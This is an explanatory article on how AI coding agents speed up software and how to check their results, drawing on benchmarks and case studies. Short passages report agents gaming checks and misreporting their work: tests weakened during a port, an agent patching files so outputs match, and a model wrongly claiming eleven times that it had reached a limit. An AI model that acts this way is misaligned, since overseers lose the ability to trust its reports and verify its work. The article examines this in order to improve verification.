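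*Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes a similar case at the video company HeyGen, where Claude Code optimized a program that decodes AI-generated video on a GPU. The agent cut the time from 14.47 to 6.64 seconds, but then kept adjusting compiler settings for gains of a fraction of a percent. The engineers added a rule that gains below 1% counted as noise, and that after two such gains in a row the agent had to make a structural change to the part of the program that a profiler showed was taking the most time. A few experiments later, the agent rewrote how the decoder stored intermediate data. This let the compiler combine many operations, which reduced the time to 4.82 seconds in one step, a 1.38x speedup. Overall, the agent achieved a 3.02x speedup.

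This rule is more specific than Woolf's paragraph, because it defines being stuck and specifies where to look next. But the HeyGen team had already found a 3x speedup by hand in 105 experiments, so they knew a better solution existed when they wrote the rule. The agent needed only 18 experiments, but the post's claim that no human was in the loop is exaggerated, because humans rewrote the instructions at the crucial moment. Somov also does not report a run without the new rule.

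### Reading before coding

The user can ask an agent to find out what others have tried instead of inventing something. SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs on cloud machines, tested this on llama.cpp, a C++ program that runs language models on ordinary computers.

The agent first worked from the code alone, trying to speed up the innermost arithmetic loops with methods such as loading data slightly earlier. Four representative changes moved the speed by between −2.8% and +0.9%, all within noise. The agent then worked out that memory reads, not arithmetic, were limiting the speed. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read the whole model, roughly 600 megabytes, from memory. At 49 tokens a second, that requires about 30 gigabytes a second, which is close to the machine's limit.

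Next the agent read research papers and studied competing programs, and the programs were more useful. For instance, it noticed that llama.cpp's GPU versions normalized a list of numbers and multiplied it by a set of weights in one pass through memory, while the CPU version used two. Its first attempt to combine the steps gave no gain because the new loop handled one number at a time, while the old loops used SIMD instructions. The agent had to write the SIMD version explicitly, and even then the change made no measurable difference by itself.

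The agent kept five of more than 30 experiments. The work took about three hours and cost $29. SkyPilot reports that text generation became 15% faster on an Intel machine and 5% faster on an ARM machine.

Those percentages are much less certain than they look. SkyPilot advises trusting a result only if the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs vary, is below 2% of the average. On the Intel machine, the original code averaged 41.4 tokens a second over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.2, or 47% of the average. Four runs at 50 tokens a second and one at 7 would produce almost exactly these figures, and in that case the original code would usually be faster than the optimized code, which averaged 47.6. In an earlier test with flash attention switched off, the original code averaged 48.9. Its speed also varied widely on the ARM machine, where the standard deviation was 21%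 of the average. The measurements for processing a prompt, as opposed to generating text, were much steadier and show gains of only 1% to 2%.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reading changes what an agent tries than that it makes the program much faster. SkyPilot also tried the method on older projects, including PostgreSQL and SQLite, and all the gains were within noise. By contrast, it cites a run on Shopify's template engine, Liquid, where an agent working from the code alone cut parsing and rendering time by 53%, a speedup of about 2.1x. The bottleneck there was visible in the source. Reading is likely to help most when the cause of the slowness is outside the source, such as in the hardware.

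Woolf's ban on importing similar crates doesn't stop an agent from reading them. A prompt could combine his request for new algorithms with SkyPilot's search for existing ones, though neither reports trying this.

### How much the person asking needs to know

Woolf's prompts contain hardly any knowledge of UMAP or Rust, so an expert might get more from the same model. Vagabond Research's *AI Does Not Replace Developers. It Amplifies What They Lack* describes an experiment that tested this on a Rust rewrite of the database SQLite. A language model had written the rewrite, which was up to 20,000 times slower than the original in an earlier test. The experimenter played three people who asked the same model to fix it: a "vibecoder" with no technical knowledge, a mid-level developer who could reason about measurements, and a database expert. The experimenter scored the attempts against six bugs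 that an earlier article had identified.

| Role | Help beyond the benchmark table | Prompts | Bugs found | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecoder | None | 7 | 2 | 4.5x |
| Mid-level developer | Query plans | 32 | 5 | 270x |
| Expert | Query plans, profilers, larger benchmarks, comparisons with two other databases | At least 38 | 4 from the first prompt | 900x |

All three started with the same six measurements. Finding one row by its ID took 6,851 times as long as in SQLite, but reading all the rows took only 38 times as long. The vibecoder pasted in the table and wrote "its kinda slow can u make it faster". The model gave every number equal weight, and it fixed compiler settings and other minor overheads.

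The mid-level developer asked why the two numbers were so different. The model's explanation was query compilation time, and the developer replied that both operations compile a query. A few prompts later the developer asked for the query plan, which describes how the database will carry out a request. It showed that the database was reading every row to find a single one, while SQLite used an index to go straight to it. Fixing this and a related bug reduced the gap from 6,851x to 36x, a speedup of 190x on that operation.

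The expert inferred the same problem from the table before writing the first prompt. Inserting rows one at a time was 615x slower than in SQLite, but inserting them in a batch was only 13x slower, so the expert also inferred that something slow was happening after every statement. The expert put both hypotheses in the prompt, and the model's first answer named the function responsible for the indexing bug.

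This is good evidence that a precise question can save a lot of searching. The three speedups are weaker evidence of how much expertise helps, because one person played all the roles and already knew about the bugs. The expert also had far better tools, although Vagabond Research says at one point that only the questions differed.

The vibecoder's run was also much shorter. The experimenter had seen the model mislead the mid-level developer, assumed the vibecoder would not catch such errors, and ended the run after seven prompts. Yet by the fifth prompt the model had identified by itself that updates were 12x slower than inserts and had begun to investigate. A 4.5x gain in seven prompts averages 1.24x per prompt, compounded, while 270x in 32 prompts averages 1.19x. The vibecoder might have run out of easy fixes soon afterwards, but the experiment stopped too early to tell.

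The model was poor at judging when to stop, regardless of who prompted it. In the expert's run, it reported eleven times that the code had reached its limit, and it was wrong every time. The expert had set a threshold for each group of problems in advance and ignored these reports. The mid-level developer had no thresholds and wrongly concluded six times that the remaining gap was fundamental. The model's poor judgement is a problem for any prompt that ends with "repeat until convergence". Woolf's target prevents an agent from claiming success before it reaches 1.2x, but after that the agent decides whether any ideas remain.

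Woolf's method falls somewhere between the vibecoder's and the expert's. He supplies little theory, but he gives the agent a threshold and tells it to profile the code and look for weaknesses. Vagabond Research used plain prompts without an agent, so its results don't show how far a vibecoder would get with Woolf's prompt. Its starting code was also badly broken, which made a speedup of several hundred times possible.

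The mid-level developer's question would be easy to add to a project like Woolf's. Suppose a new UMAP crate is ten times faster than umap-learn on 1,000 rows but only twice as fast on 100,000. The user doesn't need to know how UMAP works to show the agent both ratios and ask why they differ.

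## Where the extra speed comes from

A program can do less work or use the processor better, and there are several techniques for each. Nearest-neighbour search is simple enough to illustrate most of them, and Woolf lists several in the documentation for *nndex*, his search package. The examples below use the dataset he searched with NumPy in early 2025, which has 32,254 vectors of 768 numbers each.

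### Doing less work

A better algorithm reaches the same answer in fewer steps. Once the search program has a similarity score for every vector, it must find the three highest. Sorting all 32,254 scores takes roughly 480,000 comparisons (32,254 times its base-2 logarithm, about 15). A single pass that keeps track of the best three so far needs little more than 32,254. Woolf's NumPy code already used a similar shortcut, which moves the top scores to one end of the list without sorting the rest. The advantage of a better algorithm grows with the size of the input, unlike most gains from better use of the processor.

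Approximation can save much more work, but it may change the answer. nndex's optional approximate mode first compares shortened versions of the vectors, then calculates exact similarities for the most promising candidates. The final scores are exact, but the search can miss a true neighbour by discarding it in the first step.

An agent can also specialize the code to a known workload. Users of nndex can't add or delete vectors after loading them, so the program only has to arrange the data once. If a user confirms that every vector already has length 1, the program skips the step that rescales them. Woolf also asked his agents for "tuning profiles" suited to the input data, and he lists them among nndex's features. A profile might use one processor core for 1,000 rows and all cores for 100,000. Specialization is legitimate unless the code relies on a property that only the benchmark inputs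 have, in which case it is overfitting.

### Using the processor better

Memory layout affects speed because a processor fetches data in fixed blocks, often 64 bytes, which hold 16 four-byte numbers. Gradient-boosted trees examine one column of a table at a time, so a program can use all 16 numbers from each fetch if it stores the table column by column. If the program instead stores a 768-column table row by row, neighbouring entries in a column are 3,072 bytes apart, and it uses only one number from each fetch.

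The program can also reuse data while it is in the cache. According to Low End Mac's *Apple Silicon*, each of the M3 Pro's fast cores has 128 kilobytes of first-level data cache, enough for 42 of Woolf's vectors. If the program has many queries to answer, it can load 20 queries and 20 stored vectors and calculate all 400 dot products before fetching more data.

SIMD reduces the number of instructions. An M3 Pro core can multiply four pairs of four-byte numbers in one instruction, so a dot product of two 768-number vectors takes 192 multiplication instructions instead of 768. The Rust compiler usually won't use SIMD for a floating-point sum, because adding the numbers in a different order can change the rounding. A programmer or agent has to write the SIMD code explicitly or use a library that includes it, as nndex does with the simsimd crate.

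nndex runs its search in parallel using rayon, a crate that divides a loop among the processor's cores. With eight threads, each would search about 4,000 vectors, and the program would then merge their eight short lists of matches. The Rust compiler's memory checks also stop two threads from changing the same data at once without coordination, an error that an agent could introduce in many other languages without any warning.

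Lower numerical precision uses fewer bytes per number. Two-byte numbers take half the memory of four-byte ones, and a SIMD instruction can handle twice as many. But two-byte numbers keep only about three significant digits instead of seven, so two stored vectors that are almost equally similar to the query may swap places in the ranking.

Finally, an agent can import a faster dependency, such as faer for linear algebra. After several rounds of optimization, for example, nndex was still only as fast as NumPy, which uses BLAS, a long-established set of matrix routines. Woolf then had Opus add BLAS support and optimize further, and nndex became faster than NumPy. nndex supports BLAS only on macOS, which includes a BLAS library from Apple.

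Some of nndex's speed therefore comes from Apple's engineers. Everything Woolf lists for nndex is a known technique. He argues that code faster than anything available can't have been copied and must take an original approach, but an agent could also write such code by combining known techniques that nobody had yet put together in one package.

### A limit set by memory

An exact search has to read all 32,254 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 99 megabytes, for each query. That is far more than the processor's caches can hold. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* give the M3 Pro a memory bandwidth of 150 gigabytes a second. Reading the data therefore takes at least

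99.08 MB ÷ 150 GB/s = 0.66 milliseconds.

In Woolf's 2025 test on an M3 Pro, NumPy took 1.08 milliseconds, including the time to pick the top three matches. A program that read the same data at the full rated bandwidth would be only about 1.6x faster. Programs rarely reach that bandwidth, so the realistic limit is lower, although some of the data may stay in the cache between queries and make up for part of the difference.

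Better SIMD code or more threads can help the program approach 0.66 milliseconds but not beat it. A larger gain requires reading less memory per query. The table shows the limits for several ways to do this, counting only the time to read the data:

| Method | Data read per query | Minimum time | Maximum speedup over NumPy's 1.08 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search, four-byte numbers | 99 MB | 0.66 ms | 1.6x |
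| Two-byte numbers | 50 MB | 0.33 ms | 3.3x |
| One-byte numbers | 25 MB | 0.17 ms | 6.5x |
| Vectors shortened to 64 numbers, then an exact check of 1,000 candidates | 11 MB | 0.08 ms | 14x |
| Exact search, ten queries at once | 10 MB | 0.07 ms | 16x |

The shortened vectors and the 1,000 candidates are illustrative, since Woolf doesn't give nndex's settings. Only the batch of ten queries keeps both the exact answer and the original precision. Batching is faster because the program reads each stored vector once and uses it for all ten queries, so it doesn't help with a single query. At these speeds, arithmetic or the time spent calling Rust from Python may also become the bottleneck.

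Newer hardware doesn't change the minimum time for exact search much. Apple lists memory bandwidth of up to 170 gigabytes a second for its basic M6 chip, which would lower the minimum to 0.58 milliseconds. The older M1 Pro and M2 Pro have 200 gigabytes a second, according to MacRumors' *Apple M3 Pro Chip Has 25% Less Memory Bandwidth Than M1/M2 Pro* (2023), so their minimum would be lower still, at 0.50 milliseconds.

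This kind of calculation takes a few minutes and shows whether a target is possible. A 1.2x speedup on this search would be difficult but feasible. A second 1.2x speedup would mean finishing in 0.75 milliseconds, which would use 88% of the rated bandwidth, and a third would be impossible without changing the method. Woolf reports bigger leads over NumPy for nndex in some tests, which would require smaller inputs, a different machine or a slower NumPy.

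### The language and the algorithm

None of these techniques is unique to Rust. An experiment by Willison (2026) shows how easily someone could credit the language for a gain that came from the algorithm. He wanted to add a function to the database SQLite that turns text such as "-$1,234.56" into a number, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to compare versions in C and Rust. The Rust versions were faster on mixed data, because Rust's standard routine for reading decimal numbers was about twice as fast as C's. He then asked the model to write its own C routine that would match or beat Rust. These are the times per row, in nanoseconds, over two million rows:

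| Data | First C version | Faster of two Rust versions | New C version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 67 | 41 | 19 |
| Whole numbers only | 25 | 32 | 16 |
| Decimals only | 106 | 47 | 18 |

The first C version was already faster than Rust on whole numbers, so Rust's overall lead came entirely from the decimals. The new C version was 5.9x faster than the old one on decimals and 2.6x faster than Rust.

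The model used a method called Clinger's fast path. A standard eight-byte floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) and every power of ten up to 10²². To read 1,234.56, the program collects the digits as the whole number 123456 and divides it by 100. Both numbers are exact and the processor rounds the single division correctly, so the result is the closest floating-point number to 1,234.56. Numbers with too many digits or very large exponents need a slower method, but prices and percentages almost never do.

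In the table, whichever version was optimized most recently was ahead. This doesn't mean C is the faster language, because the same method works in Rust and Willison did not ask for a faster Rust version.

Other cases are consistent with this. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors. Zig is also a compiled language, and Willison quotes Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, as saying the port made Claude Code start only 10% faster on Linux. By contrast, Willison (2026) had Codex optimize a Python tool that took nearly an hour to import a list of San Francisco's trees into a database. Afterwards the import took about 35 seconds, roughly 100 times faster, though he doesn't say what Codex changed.

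Ronacher (2026) argues in *Fast and Hard Code* that language models make the choice of programming language matter much less, because programmers can have a model rewrite the code in a language they don't know. Rust still gives an agent control over memory and threads that ordinary Python does not. But the language is unlikely to be the main reason Woolf's crates beat libraries with a C or C++ core, such as xgboost.

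### What agents did to 32 applications

Woolf's projects don't show how often agents succeed, because he chose the problems himself. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 32 complete applications, mostly scientific programs from student supercomputing competitions. The tasks included simulating molecules, modelling air flow over a wing and assembling genomes. The programs are mostly in C, C++, Fortran and Python, so the results show how well agents optimize code in general, not Rust in particular.

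Each agent received a working program, the rules for a correct output, and eight hours. It could change the source code, compiler settings and dependencies, and run a public test of correctness and speed as often as it liked. Afterwards, a private test rebuilt the program and timed it on four or eight processor cores, usually including inputs the agent had not seen. The researchers timed the whole workflow, including loading data and writing files, so a faster inner loop helped only as much as it reduced the total time.

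A correct program's score was the share of running time it saved, 1 − (new time ÷ old time), so a 2x speedup scored 50% and a 10x speedup scored 90%. Incorrect or slower programs scored zero. The table shows results for seven of the 16 agents. The geometric mean counts failures as 1x speedups.

| Agent | Average score | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks at 1.25x or more | Tasks at 2x or more | Tasks at 10x or more |
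|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83x | 32 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94x | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42x | 25 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40x | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47x | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92x | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76x | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Across all 16 agents, 472 of the 512 programs (92%) were correct, and 346 (68%) were both correct and at least 1.25x faster. Every agent was correct on at least 26 tasks, so they differed mainly in how much speed they gained. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but scored lower than Kimi K3, which was correct on 28. Anthropic's safety system flagged three of Opus's runs as cybersecurity or biology work and stopped them. These runs count as failures, and without them Opus scores 65.6%.

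Each agent ran only once per task, so small differences between scores mean little. When the researchers repeated all the tasks with GPT-6 Astra and another agent, Hy4-Preview, the scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. The Claude agents led most of the others by more than this, but they ran in Claude Code while the GPT models ran in Codex, so the comparison is between combinations of model and software.

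These results make Woolf's range of 2x to 20x credible, but they don't show that it is typical. The best agents reached a 2x speedup on about 70% of the tasks and 10x on about 14%. Unlike Woolf's first drafts, most of the starting programs were established software, but some were not set up to run fast. For example, the GROMACS task, a molecular simulation, came with SIMD switched off, and changing the build settings alone made it 2.2x faster.

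Liu and colleagues checked how much of the speed such settings could explain by applying the same set to every task that allowed it, without changing the source code. Only GROMACS had a speedup of more than 1.25x. On eight tasks, using the highest optimization level and compiling for the exact processor changed the numerical output enough to fail the tests, which is another reason for Woolf's ban on `target-cpu=native`.

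The largest gains came from better algorithms. In one task, based on the supercomputer benchmark HPCG, the program solves a large set of equations by improving an estimate step by step. The equations' regular structure also allows a direct solution, and GPT-6 Astra's three runs achieved speedups of 29x to 37x. The speedup also depended on specialization, because the direct method would not work for equations without that structure. One agent's program was about 1.2x faster than a direct solver the researchers wrote for comparison.

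### Which changes the agents made

To study the agents' methods, Liu and colleagues analysed 480 runs by five of the weaker agents on an earlier version of the tasks. A language model labelled the changes in each final program, and the researchers checked a portion of its work. It could classify 476 of the runs, and in 115 of those the agent had kept the original approach, with no lasting optimization. The others could have more than one label:

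| Type of change | Runs | Correct | Correct and at least 1.25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different computation, or reuse of earlier results | 225 | 89% | 48% |
| Parallel threads or SIMD | 132 | 88% | 63% |
| Runtime or numerical settings | 64 | 89% | 48% |
| Different library | 46 | 85% | 57% |
| Compiler or build settings | 40 | 80% | 25% |
| Reading and writing files | 28 | 86% | 39% |

These rates partly reflect which tasks suited each technique. It is fairer to compare runs by the same model on the same task. In that comparison, runs that changed the computation scored 8.0 points higher than runs that did not, and runs that added threads or SIMD scored 8.9 points higher. The other four types showed no clear benefit, but the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for using a different library ran from 28 points worse to 14 points better.

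Progress within a run was uneven. In the 31 runs where the researchers could compare successive correct versions of a program, only 36 of 70 revisions were faster than the version before, and 26 set a new record for the run. In 11 of these runs, the last version was more than 5% slower than the best one. Noise explains some of this, since most versions were timed only once, but the pattern is still a good reason to have an agent save its fastest correct version instead of assuming that the latest is best.

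### Amdahl's law and changes that depend on each other

The formula given earlier for a program with one ported function is Amdahl's law. It implies that even if a part that takes a fraction p of the running time becomes infinitely fast, the whole program's speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − p).

One of the Accelerate Bench tasks shows how the law works in practice. QiboTN is a Python program that simulates quantum circuits, and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it much faster. Liu and colleagues took the agent's program and switched individual changes on and off. One change sent more circuits to a faster simulator. Another delayed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. These are the total times for six circuits, each in a newly started process:

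| Faster simulator | Delayed loading | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 77.0 s | 1x |
| Off | On | 76.0 s | 1.01x |
| On | Off | 50.9 s | 1.5x |
| On | On | 8.0 s | 9.6x |

With the faster simulator on, delaying library loading saved 42.9 of the remaining 50.9 seconds. Loading therefore took 84.3% of the time, and by Amdahl's law, removing it makes the program 1 / (1 − 0.843), or about 6.4x, faster. The simulator change achieved so little by itself because the program still spent 42.9 seconds loading libraries. Even an instantaneous simulation could not have made it more than 77.0 / 42.9, or 1.8x, faster.

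But Amdahl's law doesn't predict the second row of the table, because it gives the maximum speedup from changing one part of a program, not whether the change will remove the work. Loading the libraries took more than half of the original running time, yet delaying it saved only one second. The old simulator needed the libraries, so the program still had to load them slightly later. The faster simulator did not need them.

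Settings can interact as well. The researchers ran the same GROMACS source code with one or four threads, and with SIMD on or off:

| SIMD | One thread | Four threads |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 105.7 s | 30.7 s |
| On | 43.3 s | 14.5 s |

Going from one thread to four gave a 3.4x speedup without SIMD but only 3.0x with it. Amdahl's law probably explains the difference. If SIMD mostly speeds up the work that the threads can share, the remaining work takes up a larger fraction of the time, so extra threads help less.

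Using more threads can also make a program much slower. In a fluid simulation task called Palabos, an agent's parallel program took 11 minutes because it started a thread for each of the host machine's 192 processors, although the task allowed it only four cores. With four threads it took 1.5 seconds. Another agent, working on a program called HPL, optimized a multiplication routine to no effect. It compared the compiled programs and found them identical, because the application was calling a different routine.

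Liu and colleagues estimate from a reviewed sample that in 52% of the 480 runs (95% interval 41% to 63%), an optimization's speed or correctness depended on the settings or on which code the program actually ran.

This is a weakness of the simple cycle in which an agent makes one change, runs the benchmark and undoes the change if nothing improves. In the QiboTN program, an agent following that cycle would probably have discarded delayed loading if it had tried it first, and would have lost most of the eventual speedup. Woolf has his agents write down their ideas before they optimize, so he could ask them to keep the rejected ones and retry them after every large gain.

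## Checking that the faster code still gives the right answers

An agent can make a program faster by leaving out work the program needs to do. In Accelerate Bench, 8% of runs ended without a correct program. Woolf's crates were new and had no established tests, so he also had to decide what counted as a correct answer.

### What the compiler guarantees

In February Woolf quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that Rust suits agents because code that compiles is roughly correct. Woolf called this silly at a technical level. The compiler checks types and memory use, but it can't check whether a formula is correct. The faulty digit sum from Woolf's 2025 experiment would compile in Rust too.

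Arithmetic can also fail silently. A 32-bit whole number can't exceed about 4.3 billion, but 100,000 points form about 5 billion pairs. In a debug build, normally used for testing, Rust stops the program when a number gets too large. In an optimized build, used for benchmarks, the number by default wraps around to zero and keeps counting, so the total comes out as about 705 million. A crate could therefore pass all its tests on small inputs and still give a wrong answer on Woolf's largest one.

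Even Rust's guarantee of memory safety has gaps. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI system to find flaws in Rust's standard library. Some of them let a program with no unsafe code of its own trigger undefined behaviour, which means that Rust no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. These flaws were in the library's unsafe code, which assumed, for example, that functions supplied by the user work correctly. In a new machine-learning crate, though, a wrong formula is a much more likely problem.

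### Accusing the agent of cheating

In the last step of his eight-step plan, Woolf accuses the agent of cheating and tells it to match a trusted implementation more closely. Accuracy is now the goal and speed the constraint, the reverse of the earlier rounds. His two-model version limits the resulting slowdown to 5%, so a 6x speedup would fall to 5.7x at worst (6/1.05).

Woolf doesn't say what the agents found when he accused them, so the accusation may add nothing to the instruction to reduce the difference. A more specific complaint would probably help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on logic bugs, which are cases where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, eight of them in image-png, a Rust library. With only the code, the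 model found 11 bugs by reviewing it and 8 by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also stated the rule that the code broke, the model found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting proofs.

That hint was generous, because a user normally doesn't know which rule an agent's code breaks. But the user can write down several rules that must hold. In nearest-neighbour search, for example, the user can check without a trusted implementation that scores appear in descending order, and that a stored vector used as the query comes back with a score of 1, apart from rounding.

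The 5% limit is a problem if the speed came from a mistake. If an agent doubled the speed of an exact search by skipping half the vectors, putting them back would double the running time, so Woolf's instruction would rule out the only real fix. A safer instruction would apply the limit only to small gains in precision and require the agent to correct outright errors, however much that slows the code.

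Woolf says the output of his UMAP, HDBSCAN and decision-tree crates was "within similarity tolerance" of established implementations, meaning it differed from theirs by no more than an allowed amount. He doesn't give the tolerance for any of the three, and a sensible tolerance depends on the algorithm.

### Exact search and rounding

Exact nearest-neighbour search has a definite answer, so two correct programs should return the same results. Woolf compared nndex with NumPy in two ways. The first is the overlap between their lists of the k most similar vectors:

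overlap = (number of vectors on both lists) / k.

The second is the largest difference between the similarity scores that the two programs calculated. Woolf reports that the overlap was perfect and the largest difference was effectively zero.

Both the overlap and the scores need to be checked. If a program fails to rescale the query to length 1, all its scores are wrong by the same factor, but the ranking doesn't change, so the overlap is still perfect. Comparing only the scores can miss a wrong neighbour, because in a large collection it may be almost as similar to the query as the right one.

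The scores rarely match to the last digit because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. A four-byte floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits. If a program adds 1 to 100,000,000 in this format, the result rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. SIMD code changes the order because it keeps several running totals and combines them at the end. Parallel threads also change the order, and if the program combines their totals as each thread finishes, its results can vary slightly from run to run.

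For cosine similarity, a short calculation gives the largest difference that rounding can cause. Each operation on four-byte numbers has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If two vectors have length 1 and contain 768 numbers each, the error in their dot product is at most about

768 × 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00005.

Two correct programs can therefore differ by about 0.0001 at most, and are usually much closer because many of the errors cancel. A difference of 0.01 would have to come from something else, such as lower-precision numbers or a bug.

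Rounding can also swap the order of two vectors with almost equal scores. If this happens at the bottom of the list, one program may include a vector that the other leaves out, so it makes sense to check the scores of mismatched vectors before treating the mismatch as an error.

### Predictions and clusters

In gradient-boosted trees, a tiny rounding difference can lead to a visibly different model. At each branch, the program chooses the question with the best score, and a change in the seventh digit can decide between two questions that score almost the same. The later trees build on that choice, so they change too. It is more useful to compare the predictions than the trees. For regression, which means predicting a number, Woolf suggests the mean absolute error between the two programs:

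MAE = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the new program's prediction for case i, bᵢ is the trusted program's prediction, and n is the number of cases.

An average can hide a rare, large error. If two programs predict 1,000 house prices, a mean absolute error (MAE) of $100 could mean that every pair of predictions differs by $100, or that 999 pairs agree exactly and one differs by $100,000. Printing the largest difference alongside the MAE distinguishes the two cases.

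This MAE measures how much the two programs' predictions differ, not how accurate they are. Suppose a house sells for $200,000, the trusted program predicts $210,000 and the new one predicts $190,000. The predictions differ by $20,000 but are equally accurate. The user should also compare both programs' predictions with real prices, using houses outside the training data. If the training involves random sampling, the user can choose a tolerance by training the trusted program twice with different random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices) and measuring how much the two sets of predictions differ.

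HDBSCAN numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 in one program may be cluster 3 in another. The Rand index avoids this problem by considering every pair of points. It is the share of pairs on which the two programs agree, either that the points belong together or that they belong apart. But most pairs are apart when there are many clusters, so the index can be high by chance. Two unrelated groupings into ten equal clusters agree on about

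0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. If R is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, it equals (R − E)/(1 − E), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. HDBSCAN makes no random choices, so a faithful version should score very close to 1 and leave nearly the same points unassigned.

### A randomized map

UMAP has no single correct output. It uses random numbers, so different seeds produce different maps, and rotating or flipping a map makes it no better or worse. Comparing coordinates would therefore reject perfectly good programs. What matters is whether points that are close together in the original data are also close together on the map. One measure of this is neighbourhood preservation:

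Pₖ = (1/(n × k)) × Σ |Hᵢ ∩ Lᵢ|

For each point i, Hᵢ is the set of its k nearest neighbours in the original data, Lᵢ is the set of its k nearest neighbours on the map, and |Hᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| is the number of points in both sets. The formula adds up these counts over all n points. If k is 15 and the map keeps six of each point's 15 neighbours on average, the score is 0.4.

A score of 0.4 may be good or bad, depending on the data. Two dimensions generally can't preserve all the neighbourhoods from a space with 768, so even an excellent map scores below 1. A random arrangement of 100,000 points would score about 0.00015. To judge the new crate, the user can run it and umap-learn on the same data, with, say, ten seeds each, and check whether the crate's average score is lower by more than the scores normally vary between seeds.

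The check should find the original neighbours by exact search. UMAP programs usually begin with an approximate search. If the check reused those results, a faulty search would corrupt both the map and the neighbours it is compared against. Neighbourhood preservation also doesn't measure the large-scale arrangement of the map. A program could keep each small group intact but place related groups at opposite ends, so someone should also look at the maps or compare the distances between groups.

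### How small losses add up

Woolf's June prompt, which he posted as minimaxir, lets a quality measure such as accuracy fall by up to 5% from the baseline. These losses compound in the same way as the speedups, because each new run takes a new baseline that already includes them. After ten runs, the worst case is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or 60% of the original score. The table compares this loss with the speedup if every run just meets the 1.2x target:

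| Runs | Total speedup | Quality left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 95% |
| 5 | 2.5x | 77% |
| 10 | 6.2x | 60% |
| 17 | 22x | 42% |

A program that was right 90% of the time could be right only 54% of the time after ten runs. If the agent takes "5%" to mean five percentage points, accuracy could fall to 40%. For a measure where lower is better, such as mean absolute error, the error could grow by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

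Woolf doesn't report a decline like this, and it would happen only if the agent used up the whole allowance every time. But a user could easily miss it, because every run would end with a report that quality had fallen by no more than 5%.

The remedy is to measure quality against a fixed reference. Before the first run, the user can save the trusted implementation's output, along with the input data, settings and version number, somewhere the agent can't edit. The 5% limit on quality loss then applies to the whole project. If the first run uses all of it, later runs have to make the code faster without losing any more quality. The speed baseline can still change from run to run. For UMAP, umap-learn would be a better reference than the agent's first draft, because any mistake in the draft would become part of the standard.

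### Passing tests and matching outputs

A fixed reference is only useful if the comparison covers how people use the program. Anthropic ran into this problem when it ported its Messages API, the service through which customers and its own apps reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that software already in use can be harder to check than to write, because customers come to rely on odd behaviour that no test covers.

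In April, the port passed 98% of tests but matched only a quarter of traffic. Both figures can be right because a test suite may check a feature only once, however often customers use it. An error in a feature that three quarters of requests use could fail one test and spoil three quarters of the matches. Small errors also add up within a request. If a request depended on 69 independent details and each was right 98% of the time, only about 25% of requests (0.98⁶⁹) would match completely.

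More than 100 of the ported assertions, the statements in a test that specify the result, had also become too lenient to catch errors reliably. A hypothetical example is replacing "the answer equals 7" with "the answer is a number". According to menow.fr, if the program and its tests change together, a pass may only mean that the tests have become less strict.

The team therefore stopped relying on the tests and sent real requests to both versions. According to the Russian news report *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust*, they compared the results at every processing stage. Because Claude can answer the same request differently each time, they ran the model once and replayed its output through the new version, so any remaining difference had to come from the surrounding code.

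The same method would work for part of UMAP. The user could give two implementations the same neighbour lists and compare the networks they build, before either starts moving points at random. This would locate many errors more precisely than a score for the whole map, though it wouldn't show whether the final map was good.

Claude agents fixed the differences, and engineers reviewed every change. One agent made the outputs match by copying a missing tool description into the files, and an engineer rejected the fix. Woolf's instruction to minimize the difference from a trusted implementation could lead to similar patches, so someone still has to check how the agent achieved the match. Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version in September, and it used about 70% less processor time per request.

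Even a large test suite can miss errors, including when nobody weakens the tests. In a July 2026 post about its code migrations, Anthropic describes the Rust port of Bun. Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, so the team could reuse them without translating them. The port passed all of them before the developers merged it, but 19 regressions appeared afterwards. That is a small number for about a million lines of code, and the developers have since fixed them all.

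@IT's *「100万行コード移行は4年がかり」はもう昔話* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's advice for avoiding weak tests. The developer should write tests that run on both the old and the new program, and have a second agent look for assertions that became less strict. The tests must pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy.

To apply the last check to Woolf's crates, the user could replace one in 20 of nndex's results with a random vector, or shuffle some of the points in a UMAP embedding. If the comparison still reports a match, it is too lenient.

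### What agents and people report about their changes

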